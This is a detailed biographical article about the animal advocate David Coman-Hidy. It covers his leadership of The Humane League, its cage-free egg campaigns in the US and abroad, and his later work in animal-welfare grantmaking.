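# David Coman-Hidy: from The Humane League to the Navigation Fund

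## Who is David Coman-Hidy, and how did he come to lead The Humane League?

David Coman-Hidy is an animal advocate and foundation executive in the United States. He worked for eleven and a half years at The Humane League (THL), a US charity that campaigns against the abuse of animals raised for food, and led it for most of that time. He is now president of the Navigation Fund, a foundation that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb finances. In outline:

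- About autumn 2010: joins THL as its organiser in Boston and its second full-time employee.
- 2013: takes charge of THL, first as executive director and later as president.
- April 2022: leaves THL; Vicky Bond, head of its British branch, succeeds him.
- 2023 to now: president of the Navigation Fund, which launched publicly that year.

Coman-Hidy joined The Humane League in about October 2010. This date is calculated from his farewell email of 8 April 2022, in which he counted 11 and a half years at the group (The Humane League, *Celebrating 11 years at THL, and a new beginning*, 2022). He would have been 20 or 21 when he joined, since the journalist Gunther gave his age as 26 in January 2016 (*The Humane League*, 2016).

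### Cages, campaigns and two outside organisations

Most of his work at THL concerned hens. The egg industry's standard housing was the battery cage, a small wire cage that farms stack in rows inside a shed. A hen in one has less floor space than a sheet of paper. Boston University's *BU to Take Its Eggs Cage-Free* (early 2012) reported that she also has no room to turn around, nest, perch or bathe in dust. Wagner (2025) reports in *The Humane League Celebrates 20 Years of Progress for Farm Animals* that over 98% of American laying hens lived in cages in 2005.

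"Cage-free" has a narrower meaning than many shoppers think. The hens live in large flocks in a barn, where they can walk, spread their wings, nest and perch. The barn may be crowded, and the hens may never go outdoors. Coman-Hidy acknowledged these limits when he told Boston University to think of the battery cage as solitary confinement and of cage-free as "general population prison".

In a corporate campaign, a group negotiates with a company over what it buys and applies public pressure if the company refuses. Coman-Hidy told Animal Charity Evaluators (2014) that THL's tactics included petitions, critical websites and contacting a company's distributors. A successful campaign against cages ends in a cage-free commitment, which is a company's public promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, usually by a stated year.

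Much of the public information about his years at THL comes from notes that two organisations published of their interviews with him. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) is a nonprofit that reviews animal charities and recommends some of them to donors. It began in 2012 as Effective Animal Activism, according to Hear This Idea's *Leah Edgerton and Manja Gärtner on Animal Charity Evaluation*. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, granted THL $1 million in February 2016 for its cage-free campaigns. The interview notes are detailed, but they mostly summarise his own view of his group.

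### The Humane League before he joined

Nick Cooney, a Philadelphia activist, founded The Humane League in 2005. It incorporated on 14 April of that year as The Humane League of Philadelphia, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of The Humane League*. It has no connection with the much larger Humane Society of the United States. The Humane League UK's *Looking Back as We Look Forward to an Exciting Change Ahead* traces the group's beginnings to a few people who protested outside restaurants on cold nights against foie gras, the enlarged liver of force-fed ducks and geese.

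The Philadelphia Inquirer's *City's foie gras foes put heat on chefs* (2007) describes those protests in June 2007, when Cooney and about a dozen others picketed with placards twice a week under the name Hugs for Puppies. The protests already resembled a small corporate campaign, in that they targeted a named business over a single product and would stop once the business dropped it. Their effect was hard to judge. The restaurateur Stephen Starr took foie gras off his menus but would not credit the protesters, saying that deep down he had agreed with them. Another chef, David Ansill, said he sold a little more foie gras when they were outside. Georges Perrier, the best known of the targets, went to court and won a compromise that kept the pickets away from his front door.

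By 2008 the group had also turned to institutions. Student activists persuaded the University of Pennsylvania and 21 Catholic schools to give up eggs from caged hens, according to The Humane League's *20 years, for the animals*, which also counts 225 animals rescued from farms and laboratories that year. Rescue was still part of the mission in December 2010, when This Vegan Mom's *Interview Series #18* (2010) introduced Cooney as founder and director. The group's revenue was tiny, at $65,393 in 2009 and $133,925 in 2010, according to Timelines Wiki. Even in 2011 it spent only about $32,000 on pay, according to the tax filings compiled in ProPublica's *The Humane League*.

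### Leaflets and campuses

Coman-Hidy had meant to go into party politics. He studied political communication at Emerson College in Boston and worked on election campaigns. In a 2015 radio interview, he told the broadcaster Caryn Hartglass of the nonprofit Responsible Eating and Living that he had burned out on campaigns. He felt that his colleagues cared more about petty politics and their careers than about improving anything. By then he was a vegan. He had read the philosopher Peter Singer at college and described his own thinking as utilitarian, meaning that he judged an action by how much suffering it prevented. Cooney had been running THL with only volunteers to help, and when he had raised enough to pay one more person, he hired Coman-Hidy to do the same work in Boston.

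Some of that work took place in the car parks of the Warped Tour, a travelling summer music festival, where THL joined another group, Vegan Outreach, in leafleting the crowds. In a letter to ACE, Coman-Hidy (2014) wrote that Vegan Outreach printed booklets featuring the tour's bands, while THL paid the costs and supplied most of the people, who handed out between 6,000 and 10,000 booklets a night as the audience left. Over the roughly two-month tour, they gave away 330,000 booklets in 2012 and 317,660 in 2013. The leafleters slept in the homes of local activists almost every night. In a conversation with Vicky Bond that The Humane League published on his departure, he recalled sleeping on floors and eating beans from the can. He told Hartglass that a summer in a car with Cooney, Jon Camp of Vegan Outreach and other full-time activists had shown him that a person could make a life of this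 work.

In Boston he spoke in high schools, recruited volunteers and helped students campaign against battery-cage eggs in their dining halls. Emerson, his old college, was an early success. Emerson College (2011) reported in February that its dining service had started by offering cage-free eggs to students who asked for them while it prepared a fuller change.

One such campaign succeeded at Boston University in about one semester, in the autumn of 2011. Members of the student Vegetarian Society met dining officials, who were reluctant to act without support from across the campus. The students then collected 1,500 signatures and ran a survey in which 97% wanted only cage-free eggs, whatever the cost. The Student Union voted unanimously for the change in early December, and the administration agreed soon afterwards.

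### Why Harvard took over a year

The Harvard campaign took longer than the other local campaigns, which had each lasted a few months. Marina Bolotnikova, then in her first year, started a petition there at the beginning of the 2010–11 academic year, and the university did not give way until October 2011. Coman-Hidy remembered month 13 as the low point, when he was still a novice and had begun to think he would never win.

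Harvard had already switched its shell eggs, the ones that cooks boil or fry, to cage-free in 2007, after an earlier student campaign. Edelman reported at the time that these were about a quarter of the eggs the university used. The rest, liquid eggs for omelettes and scrambled eggs, still came from caged hens. In April 2011 Ted Mayer, who oversaw dining, published a refusal to go further. According to Weinberg's *Donors Push For Cage Free Eggs*, he objected that a full switch would cost about $100,000 and that cage-free barns had problems of their own, among them crowding, de-beaking and birds that attacked one another. Bolotnikova believed that money was the real obstacle.

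Money cannot be the whole explanation, though. Boston University had also switched its shell eggs earlier, and it expected the full change to cost $80,000 a year, not much less than Harvard's estimate. The officials' attitudes differed. Boston University's officials asked for proof of student support and gave in when they had it, while Harvard's kept arguing after they received a petition with some 5,000 signatures. Boston University's students also had an advantage because Harvard had already switched by the time their administration decided.

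Once the petition was exhausted, the students, with THL's help, targeted Harvard's income by writing to members of three societies of Harvard benefactors. In September 2011 Coman-Hidy told Weinberg that 21 donors had pledged to give nothing more until the dining halls were entirely cage-free. Hodges (2011) noted on 12 October, in *Harvard students push for all cage-free eggs*, that the undergraduate council had passed a resolution in support. Students also raised the matter with the university's president, Drew Faust, during her office hour, and she encouraged them to keep talking to the dining service.

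Less than a week after Hodges's article, Harvard announced that all its eggs would be cage-free from 31 October. Coman-Hidy has credited "last-ditch-effort tactics", of which he names only the approach to major donors. David Davidson, Harvard's new managing director of dining, gave other reasons, telling The Harvard Crimson (2011) that customers wanted the change and that lower overheads and good prices had made it affordable. The student newspaper's editorial *Cage-Free At Last* (2011) credited the combination of a precise demand, a large petition, alumni money and access to the president. The editorial was not a neutral source, because Bolotnikova was one of the paper's editorial editors.

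The timing supports Coman-Hidy's account, because Harvard's year of refusals ended within weeks of the donors' pledges. But the savings were also real, and they removed the objection Harvard had pressed hardest. The pledges probably made refusal more expensive at the same time as the savings reduced the cost of agreeing. Coman-Hidy's role is also easy to overstate, since Weinberg described a campaign that students organised with THL's help, and the editorial credited only the students.

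### When he took charge, and under what title

Coman-Hidy was campaign coordinator during the Harvard campaign and director of campaigns by early 2012. Cooney was stepping back around this time, though he stayed on the board. InfluenceWatch's *Humane League* dates the end of Cooney's term as executive director to 2011, while ACE's notes from March 2014 place his departure from day-to-day work about two years earlier.

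The Humane League's 2022 biography of Coman-Hidy lists him as president from 2013 to 2022, but no document from the first years of that period gives him that title. He signed his letter to Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) on 1 April 2014 as executive director, and he still held that title when ACE interviewed him on 16 September 2016 (Animal Charity Evaluators, 2016). Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with The Humane League* (2017), dated 28 February 2017, lists him as president.

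The tax filings suggest why. Coman-Hidy is listed as executive director in the 2015 filing, Cooney as unpaid president in the 2016 filing, and Coman-Hidy as president in the 2017 filing. "President" seems to have been a board member's title until the group gave it to its chief executive in late 2016 or early 2017. The biography therefore uses Coman-Hidy's last title for his entire time as leader.

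The 2013 date relies on that biography, but a detail in his 2014 letter fits it. He wrote that executive director and director of campaigns had been a single position in 2013, as one would expect if the director of campaigns had moved up and kept his old job. It is less clear who ran the group day to day in 2012. The organisation was still small when he took over, with $559,054 in contributions in 2013 and ten employees by March 2014.

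### How he presented the group

When Hartglass interviewed him on the radio in 2015, he had led THL for about two years. He said its mission was to reduce "as much suffering as we possibly can", whether by turning people vegan or by getting companies to drop their worst practices. He said THL never praised a "humane" egg farm and spoke only of the cruelty of cages and of boycotting them. He liked the group's name because everyone thinks of themselves as humane, and a name with "vegan" in it would have made companies harder to reach.

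He also said that probably 95% of THL's resources went into vegan advocacy. That seems too high, since he had written in a letter the year before that the group's city directors spent a quarter of their time in 2013 on campaigns. The claim fits the group's spending better, because online advertisements alone took half of its programme spending that year. He gave the figure while defending Meatless Mondays, a scheme for meat-free school meals once a week, against vegans who thought it too timid, and he may have rounded up for the audience.

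He told the same audience that cage-free campaigns did more than change how hens were housed. Cage-free eggs cost more, so each switch narrowed the price gap between eggs and plant-based substitutes. He agreed with Hartglass that the final aim was for companies to stop using eggs, but he asked institutions for less because "you have to work with what you can win". By then THL was targeting large dining companies rather than single universities. He told her that it had drawn up a list of the 50 largest and had worked through eight or nine of them.

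## How did the campaigns against cages work, and what did they achieve?

A corporate campaign began with a target, which THL could choose from its list of the 50 largest dining companies. According to Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?*, the American groups went through the food business one sector at a time, so that each company that agreed put pressure on its direct competitors. They started with catering companies, then moved on to fast-food chains, manufacturers and finally grocers. The groups also settled on a single clear demand, which seemed more reasonable than the different requests companies had previously heard from different groups.

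The campaigners then asked the company for a meeting. They requested a cage-free policy with a completion date and explained what would happen if the company refused. Many companies agreed once they saw the campaign plan. Aaron Ross, who led THL's negotiations with companies around the world, told Open Philanthropy that the overwhelming majority of commitments came from negotiation without a campaign. In those cases, the threat of a campaign gave the negotiators leverage.

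If a company refused or would not meet, campaigners increased the pressure in stages. Supporters signed petitions, commented on the company's Facebook page, and phoned and emailed its staff. Protesters, some in chicken costumes, stood outside its headquarters and branches. Campaigners bought advertisements near the head office and, for the most stubborn companies, in newspapers and on television. They filed shareholder resolutions and recruited celebrities such as Brad Pitt and Ryan Gosling to write letters. In Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with David Coman-Hidy of The Humane League* (2017), Coman-Hidy said that THL used its meetings with companies to gauge which tactics agitated them most, and had learned from them that street demonstrations worked.

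THL told Open Philanthropy in February 2017 that it would push for fewer caveats and tighter language in future commitments. After a company made a commitment, campaigners followed up for years, asking for progress figures and threatening a new campaign if the company fell behind. Coman-Hidy said in 2017 that THL intended to make an example of the first companies to default, so that they would not set a precedent for the rest.

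### Five weeks at Aramark

THL soon applied the method to broilers, chickens raised for meat. It agreed on a standard set of demands with the Humane Society of the United States (HSUS), Mercy For Animals and other groups, then opened the joint initiative with a campaign against Aramark, a large catering company. Aramark accepted the demands after five weeks. Within 30 minutes its largest competitor, Compass Group, made the same commitment, and by July 2017 some 40 companies had signed on, as Coman-Hidy told Animal Charity Evaluators.

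Competition explains much of this. A caterer that pays more for chicken than its rivals may lose contracts on price, but that risk shrinks once its biggest rival has accepted the same cost. The remaining companies also find it harder to argue that the change is impossible, and they know campaigners are now free to choose another target. Suppliers add to the effect over time. Some fast-food chains promised early on to buy just 2 to 5% of their eggs cage-free, and Open Philanthropy credits those small orders with getting producers to build capacity that later made large orders easier.

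However, Compass had presumably prepared its answer while it watched what was happening to Aramark, because half an hour is too short for any company to work out a new purchasing policy.

In July 2019 Coman-Hidy counted 134 broiler commitments in the United States, but McDonald's was still holding out, and THL had started several side campaigns to pressure it. Ross and his colleague Alex Suchy later told Open Philanthropy that activists had expected their long work on eggs to speed up the broiler campaigns more than it did.

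### The American pledges

By the time the large egg campaigns started, other people had done years of preparation. Undercover investigators had filmed inside egg farms for 15 years. Campus campaigns, which began at well-known universities such as Stanford, had trained activists and pressured the caterers that ran university dining halls. In 2008 Californians voted for a law on hen housing, and in 2010 the state legislature extended it to all eggs sold in the state.

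The campaign then paused in 2011, when HSUS made a deal with the egg producers' trade association to seek a national law requiring larger, "enriched" cages. Pork and beef producers feared the precedent and lobbied against the law. Congress refused to pass it, and the deal collapsed in 2014. The animal groups went back to pressing companies. Aramark and Sodexo pledged to drop caged eggs in early 2015, and McDonald's did so for North America that September. Taco Bell, Wendy's and other chains followed within months.

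In February 2016, Open Philanthropy granted THL $1 million over two years, part of $3 million it divided among THL, HSUS's farm animal campaign, Mercy For Animals and the US branch of Compassion in World Farming. The groups could now run bigger campaigns and more of them at once. A few months later, Safeway, Kroger, Albertsons and Walmart agreed to go cage-free. Campaigns from early 2015 onwards won pledges from over 200 US companies, including the 25 largest grocers and 16 of the 20 largest fast-food chains.

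The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated that these pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens would affect about 225 million birds, or roughly 70% of the country's non-organic flock. Earlier pledges had covered less than 5%. In both cases, most of the hens were still in cages when the companies signed.

The four groups did different jobs. THL put pressure on companies. Coman-Hidy told Animal Charity Evaluators that THL did no undercover investigations and seldom met egg producers. He admitted that its reputation as the "bad cop" made companies unlikely to share internal information with it the way they did with Compassion in World Farming, which tracks progress on egg pledges. HSUS had won early corporate pledges and was the strongest of the groups on legislation.

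### Proposition 12

Coman-Hidy saw company pledges as a step toward laws, because large buyers that had promised to give up caged eggs would have no commercial reason to fight a ban. In July 2017 he expected a new ballot initiative in California to become a major part of THL's work. Voters approved the initiative, Proposition 12, in November 2018. It bans the sale in California of eggs from caged hens.

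In Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with David Coman-Hidy and Andrea Gunn of The Humane League* (2019), Coman-Hidy called the vote probably the biggest American achievement of the year that THL had been part of, "in coalition with a bunch of groups". THL had not originally planned to work on the initiative, but put as much as it could into it. But he had earlier described THL's part in such votes as a supporting one. THL was good at bringing out volunteers to collect signatures, and it had sent many of them to Massachusetts for Question 3, a similar measure that passed in 2016.

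### Taking the method abroad

THL started the Open Wing Alliance (OWA) in 2016 to win the same kind of pledges in other countries. THL chose to work mainly through existing local groups instead of opening its own offices everywhere, because these groups already had volunteers and knew what would persuade companies in their countries. THL had hoped the alliance would have 20 members, and it had almost 40 by July 2017.

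Alexandria Beck, then the alliance's director, explained the arrangement in a 2019 talk in London. Members share one goal, the end of battery cages, and accept some basic rules, but otherwise choose their own tactics. THL gives them a free campaign manual, an online library, training and small grants, and brings them together at global and regional summits. New members can ask for personal training from a more experienced group.

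In 2016 THL gave the Danish group Anima $10,000 and spent three days in Copenhagen training its campaigners. THL told Open Philanthropy that every Danish supermarket had made a cage-free commitment within months, and that Anima had then helped persuade the supermarket chain Netto to do the same in Poland. In January 2017 the alliance awarded grants of up to $20,000 to groups in five countries. It looked for groups that had campaigned successfully and whose budgets the money would noticeably increase. By 2019 a single round of grants totalled about $820,000 for 24 groups.

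The alliance also let campaigners press a multinational in many countries at once. Hilton published a global cage-free policy 24 hours after the alliance launched a campaign against it. Local groups can use a global policy to ask why the company's branch in their country has done nothing, and local pledges strengthen the case for a global policy.

The American tactics did not work everywhere. In Japan it was hard even to get a meeting with an executive, and some of the tactics were illegal in other countries. Beck said campaigning was practically impossible in many Asian countries, so members there cooperated more with companies. In Taiwan the alliance's local member, EAST, set up a network of egg producers because many companies could not find enough cage-free eggs.

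### Who negotiated with Carrefour

The best-documented negotiation abroad was with Carrefour, one of the two largest retailers in France. In September 2016 Ross met its executives at their headquarters in Massy, outside Paris. He asked them to go cage-free and warned that if they refused, the alliance and L214, a French animal group, would try to link Carrefour's name with animal cruelty wherever the company operated. The two sides could not agree on a deadline, and Ross left discouraged.

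The talks continued, and a few months later Carrefour agreed to sell only cage-free eggs in France. L214 already had a relationship with the company, and its presence showed that the alliance could run a serious campaign in France. The other leading French retailers followed in the next few months. Carrefour's branch in Taiwan later became the first supermarket in Asia to commit to going cage-free, and Carrefour's French offices helped a Turkish group win a cage-free commitment from CarrefourSA, a large retailer in Turkey.

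Open Philanthropy credits this success to Ross and L214 and does not mention Coman-Hidy. His role in the alliance was mostly to decide how much of THL's money and staff it should get. In 2019 he told Animal Charity Evaluators that THL wanted to keep raising its spending on the alliance until the returns began to fall. He also said that partner groups had won many of the hundreds of pledges in Europe and Latin America, and that it was hard to tell how far THL was responsible for each.

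### How many hens left their cages

USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* (2026) gives the share of American laying hens that live outside cages, including those on organic farms. The last row of the table comes from market analyst Videnova's article *US egg producers squeezed between cheap eggs and costly corn* (2026), which cites USDA data.

| Date | Share of hens outside cages | Number of hens |
|---|---|---|
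| End of 2014 | 10.5% | 33.2 million |
| End of 2016 | 13.4% | 42.9 million |
| End of 2019 | 23.4% | 79.7 million |
| End of 2021 | 33.6% | 111.1 million |
| End of 2022 | 33.4% | 106.0 million |
| End of 2024 | 38.7% | 120.2 million |
| End of 2025 | 45.8% | 140.5 million |
| March 2026 | 46.4% | 146.4 million |
| August 2026 | almost 48% | 150.7 million |

The cage-free share was therefore already above 10% when the large campaigns began. It rose slowly while companies were signing pledges in 2015 and 2016, and much faster once they had to keep them. Coman-Hidy's estimate of about 20% in July 2019 fits the official series, and about a third of hens were cage-free when he left THL in April 2022. The August figure also agrees with two government reports from July. USDA (2026) put the cage-free flock at 148.8 million, and USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) counted 312 million hens laying table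 eggs, so 47.7% were cage-free.

The cage-free pledges were supposed to affect about 225 million non-organic hens, and many were due by the end of 2025. At that point, 119.6 million non-organic hens lived outside cages, just over half the promised number. More than 24 million had already lived outside cages in 2014.

The Welfare Footprint Project, which studies how long animals spend in pain, estimated that moving a hen from a cage to a cage-free aviary cuts her time in "disabling" pain by 64% and in the milder "hurtful" pain by 57%. Open Philanthropy's article on the US campaigns acknowledged that the benefits might be smaller than the funder had first thought.

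Outside the United States, the Open Wing Alliance mostly counts pledges. It had won more than 2,500 cage-free commitments by 2024. The Humane League's *What the Open Wing Alliance Made Possible in 2025* lists 82 member groups in 72 countries, 216 new cage-free policies that year, and $2.1 million in grants to 36 organisations. The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* (2025) counts 84 member groups.

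### How much credit the campaigns deserve

Open Philanthropy cautioned in its account of the American victories that much or all of the success may have been inevitable once companies had made the early pledges, which came before its grants. The dates partly support this, since Aramark, Sodexo and McDonald's had all agreed by September 2015, five months before THL received its $1 million.

The article's author was nevertheless confident that the pledges would not have happened without the advocates' work. Both views could be true, since campaigners could have started a chain of concessions that would have continued without the new money. But the big grocers gave in only after major campaigns, which the grants helped to pay for. THL also told Open Philanthropy in 2017 that more campaigning had brought more victories and that it should have launched more campaigns early on, though it had an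 interest in telling its funder this. Even so, the money probably brought many pledges forward, and earlier pledges spare hens years in cages.

Laws are another possible explanation for the hens' progress. *Tactics In Practice*, by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, warns that peaks in corporate commitments do not prove that outreach caused them. Ten US states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of caged eggs, and the European Union has banned battery cages since 2012, though it still allows larger cages. A company that must stop selling caged eggs in California may find it convenient to promise the same elsewhere.

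Coman-Hidy's idea of the bridge is a partial reply, because under it the laws are one result of the company campaigns. The same groups also worked to pass several of the laws. That strengthens the case for the movement as a whole, but it makes THL's corporate campaigns harder to assess separately. No published figure shows how much of the 107 million-hen increase in the American cage-free flock between 2014 and 2025 came from pledges and how much came from laws.

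In its later profile of the alliance, Open Philanthropy wrote more confidently that caged hens are very unlikely to be freed without outreach or campaigns. This claim is most convincing for countries with no law against cages and few earlier pledges, such as Turkey, where a local group won its first commitments with a few emails and conversations.

### Pledges that companies have not kept

The alliance's record on pledges that have come due looks excellent. As of April 2024, 89% of companies with deadlines up to 2023 had met them. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) put the next year's figure, for deadlines up to 2024, at 92%.

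When Carley Betts (2025) posted the 92% figure on a forum, a reader pointed out that it counts companies regardless of size. If small companies keep their promises more often than large ones, the share of hens that benefit is lower. The figure also leaves out pledges due in 2025, the deadline for nearly 40% of all companies with commitments.

Some companies have not kept those pledges. Kroger, one of the major victories of 2016, missed its 2025 deadline, according to *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* by Humane World for Animals (formerly HSUS). *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026), a THL press release, lists Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods among the manufacturers that removed their policies and missed the deadline. Among the companies that kept their pledges, it lists Hershey, which has used only cage-free eggs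 since 2022, and Campbell's, which completed its switch in 2025.

The gap is widest in Asia, which produces about 60% of the world's eggs. In October 2026 more than fifty advocates gathered in Bangkok to protest against ten international companies that had promised to be cage-free worldwide by 2025. According to the advocates' press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), none had confirmed meeting the promise in Asia as of early November. The hotel company IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels complied with its egg policy, compared with none in Greater China. In 2023 Unilever had reached 100% in Europe and North America but only 7% in Asia and Oceania, and it has said it will end its global commitment. Sodexo has moved its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries.

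The companies mostly blame supply and cost. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, and says it will monitor their "availability and affordability" elsewhere. The explanation is plausible in parts of Asia, where over 90% of hens were in cages in 2019. It is much weaker in the United States, where Videnova reports that cage-free production has outgrown demand and that some producers now sell cage-free eggs as ordinary ones. An American company that still buys caged eggs can therefore buy cage-free ones instead, though it may have to pay more.

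Campaigners have responded with more pressure. The German retailer REWE reinstated its commitment eleven days after the alliance named it in a 2025 report, and said it was 83% of the way to meeting it. Best Western had published no progress figures for years, but after protests outside its hotels it reported that about 70% of its eggs worldwide were cage-free. Other companies have held out, and The Humane League's *Tell Corporate Execs* accuses six, including Unilever and Aldi Süd, of abandoning their pledges. Before the 2025 deadline, Ross had told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect every company to meet it, but hoped that enough would to shift the whole market.

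## How did he run The Humane League, and what did he do after leaving it?

When Coman-Hidy took charge, THL took in a little over half a million dollars a year. In 2015 it raised $1.7 million, beating its goal of $1.3 million. In September 2016 he told Animal Charity Evaluators that he expected about $3.5 million for the year, and the total came to nearly $5 million. He attributed the difference to Open Philanthropy's grants. He thought the grants had also made THL look legitimate to Silicon Valley donors and to effective altruists, people who try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good.

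| Year | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.7 million | Money raised |
| 2016 | Nearly $5 million | Money raised |
| 2017 | $5–6 million | Fundraising forecast, made in July |
| 2018 | $7.4 million | Budget |
| 2021 | $10–12 million | THL's own revenue forecast |
| 2022 | $17.8 million | Revenue |

The figures up to 2018 come from his interviews with ACE, and the last two come from ACE's reviews. He left in April 2022, so his successor ran The Humane League for most of that year.

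THL had ten employees in March 2014. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) counted the equivalent of 66 full-time staff in 2020, 60.5 in 2021 and 100.8 in 2022. When he left, Coman-Hidy put the number at "well over 100" people across many countries. He may have been counting individuals rather than full-time equivalents, since ACE's 2023 review also gives a total of 152 that includes part-time staff and contractors.

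The group opened branches in Mexico in 2015, Britain in 2016 and Japan in 2017. The Mexican and British branches became independent charities with their own boards, but they still needed American money. In 2020 the US organisation was the Mexican branch's only funder. The Mexican branch has since closed, and by 2023 the Japanese team was preparing to separate and take a new name.

Coman-Hidy told ACE in 2016 that relying on a few large donors was a weakness. In 2018 THL was recruiting small donors by post and online, and hoped not to need another Open Philanthropy grant, but it also received a $10 million donation that year, payable over four years. By May 2022 Open Philanthropy had given THL more than $21 million, according to a wiki entry that Leo (2022) edited. Large funders were therefore still paying for much of THL's work when he left.

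### From phone calls to three-year plans

THL was informal in its early years. Coman-Hidy recalled in 2019 that five years earlier, a leader with an idea for a new project could phone some people and start it. By 2017 he and his vice presidents were meeting every week and spending a weekend each quarter on strategy. In 2018 a volunteer consultant helped them write their first formal plan, with goals for each department and a review every quarter. He said the leaders generally talked a decision through until they agreed.

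The work also shifted away from vegan advocacy. By July 2017 he estimated that local organisers spent 40–50% of their time on campaigns against companies. Some offices stopped printing vegetarian restaurant guides, and staff gave fewer classroom talks. He told Animal Charity Evaluators that THL changed because it was unsure how well outreach to individuals worked and expected the broiler campaign to be difficult.

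He named much the same strengths each year: an aggressive campaign team, a network of volunteers, good relations with other groups and high morale. The weaknesses changed as the organisation grew. In 2016 he worried that few people had heard of THL and that its mailing list was small. A year later the problem was growth, because THL seemed to be almost doubling every year and many of its managers were young and inexperienced. THL sent all of them on a training course.

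In July 2018 he and Andrea Gunn, THL's executive vice president, gave an interview to Animal Charity Evaluators (2018). They said THL had not expanded any American programme that year, so that support staff could catch up. The fundraising team had grown from two people to six. THL had also spent about $300,000 on pay rises, and would put any spare money towards further rises before most new hires.

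By 2019 Coman-Hidy considered distance THL's biggest weakness. The group had no offices, and its staff worked from home in several countries and time zones. It had also taken about a year to find a public relations director. He and Gunn were reorganising the group at the time, and both admitted mistakes to Animal Charity Evaluators. He said he had managed too many people himself and kept putting off a solution, so he was probably not always working on what mattered most. Gunn said she had at first explained the reorganisation so poorly that staff suspected secrets. She then dispelled their suspicions with a memo and a call to all staff.

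He also gave up some control. Leaders from the other countries joined what had been an American leadership team, and the board grew from four members in July 2019 to seven by November 2020. He welcomed THL becoming more professional, saying that a job there was no longer "like running away to the circus with a bunch of kids".

### What the evaluators found

ACE has named THL a Top Charity, its highest rating, since August 2012. It did so again in November 2021, five months before Coman-Hidy left (Chang, 2021, *The Humane League Named 2021 Top Charity by Animal Charity Evaluators*). Donations that ACE influenced made up 17% of THL's revenue from 2016 to 2019.

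ACE's early praise for the workplace deserves less weight than its later findings. In 2016 it only asked each charity's leaders about their culture, according to *Some updates to our charity evaluation process* (2019). In 2017 it began checking their answers with two randomly chosen employees, and in 2018 it introduced staff surveys. The evidence for the high morale Coman-Hidy described in 2016 was therefore his own account and an internal survey.

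The staff survey in the review by Animal Charity Evaluators (2020) mostly supported him. About 97% of respondents agreed that the leaders paid attention to strategy, 88% that they were open with staff and 83% that pay was adequate. Overall engagement was above the average for the charities under review. (The review dates his presidency from 2012, a year earlier than THL does.)

In the same survey, a third of respondents wanted changes to how THL evaluated their performance, and some disliked giving feedback on colleagues under their own names. Only 58% agreed that the staff came from diverse backgrounds. Respondents had experienced or witnessed harassment or discrimination about as often as staff at the average charity ACE reviewed, and some reported gender discrimination. ACE said it was "not highly concerned", because THL had complaint procedures and 97% of respondents felt that THL protected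 its workers. That is only partly reassuring, since a high percentage can hide the experience of the few people who were treated badly.

Coman-Hidy and Gunn had already called THL "a very white organization" in 2018, which they blamed on the small pool of applicants. They responded by hiding applicants' names in skills tests, advertising more widely and recruiting students through the campus programme. They also planned to meet Encompass, a group that works on racial equity in the animal movement. A year later lawyers were still finalising the contract with Encompass, and Gunn expected the make-up of the staff to take years to change.

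ACE's main concern in 2020 was that THL might have reached a size where it needed a different structure to keep growing. ACE estimated that THL could use only about $1.1 million beyond its expected income in 2021. THL said it had slowed its growth on purpose. In its 2023 review, the year after Coman-Hidy left, ACE said the personnel team had been short-staffed but was now complete. ACE had no major concerns about the leadership by then.

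### The handover to Vicky Bond

Coman-Hidy met Vicky Bond, a British vet, at a conference on animal sentience in Berlin, where she was living. She had worked for another animal group, persuading food companies in Europe and parts of Africa to improve their suppliers' standards. He told her about The Humane League (THL), which was just starting in Britain, and asked whether she would be interested. In a conversation that THL published in 2022, she told him that she had been unable to make further progress with companies without the threat of bad publicity, and that THL's fierceness appealed to her.

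At first the British branch consisted of Bond, who met with the companies, and Pru Elliott, who campaigned against them. Bond became managing director once the team had grown to six, and the branch had nearly 30 staff when she left to lead all of THL. She planned to focus on making companies keep their existing pledges and to expand THL's work on US state laws.

Coman-Hidy's last day at The Humane League was 8 April 2022. In his farewell email, which the organization sent to supporters, he wrote that he would work on large projects for the animal movement, "with a focus on supporting smaller organizations' funding and growth". He gave no reason for leaving.

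### Advice, grants and a board seat

In line with that plan, he next became a partner at Sharpen Strategy, a consultancy that coaches animal groups, and was there by March 2023. Animal Defense Partnership's undated *David's Bio* describes the work as giving new and high-impact organisations support, guidance and connections. It also lists him as a fund manager at the Animal Welfare Fund and a board member of Sentient Media, a nonprofit that publishes journalism about farmed animals. No public record shows when either of those two roles began or ended.

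The Animal Welfare Fund is part of EA Funds, which pools donations from effective altruists. The fund's managers investigate applications and decide which to support. Zhang, Greig and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2022 to March 2024* that the fund paid 109 grants over those 23 months, averaging about $64,000. It turned down nearly three quarters of the applications that passed a first screening.

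Many of the grants went to groups of the size he had said he wanted to help. Most of one $30,000 grant went towards a year's salary for the director of Kafessiz Türkiye, a Turkish group with three full-time staff. Another grant, of $40,000, went to the only organisation in Ghana that campaigned against cages, although some managers thought its plans were too ambitious for a first year.

In July 2022 the fund also gave $66,000 to Sentient Media to train writers in neglected regions and $74,876 to THL's British branch. Zhang and colleagues do not say who handled either grant. The fund barred anyone significantly involved with an organisation from deciding on its grants, so if Coman-Hidy was already a manager and on Sentient Media's board, he should have had no part in that organisation's grant.

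Before he joined Sentient Media's board, he had endorsed the organization as president of THL. He praised it for bringing more visitors to THL's website and getting THL onto Google's first page.

### Reform or abolition

On 30 March 2023, while Coman-Hidy was at Sharpen, the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp released an interview with him titled *David Coman-Hidy on welfare vs abolitionism and promising strategies to help animals*. He was the first guest of its hosts, Amy Odene and James Ozden. They discussed an old dispute among animal advocates over whether to seek gradual improvements in welfare or demand only the end of animal farming. According to *Announcing a new animal advocacy podcast*, they also discussed the pros and cons of measurability.

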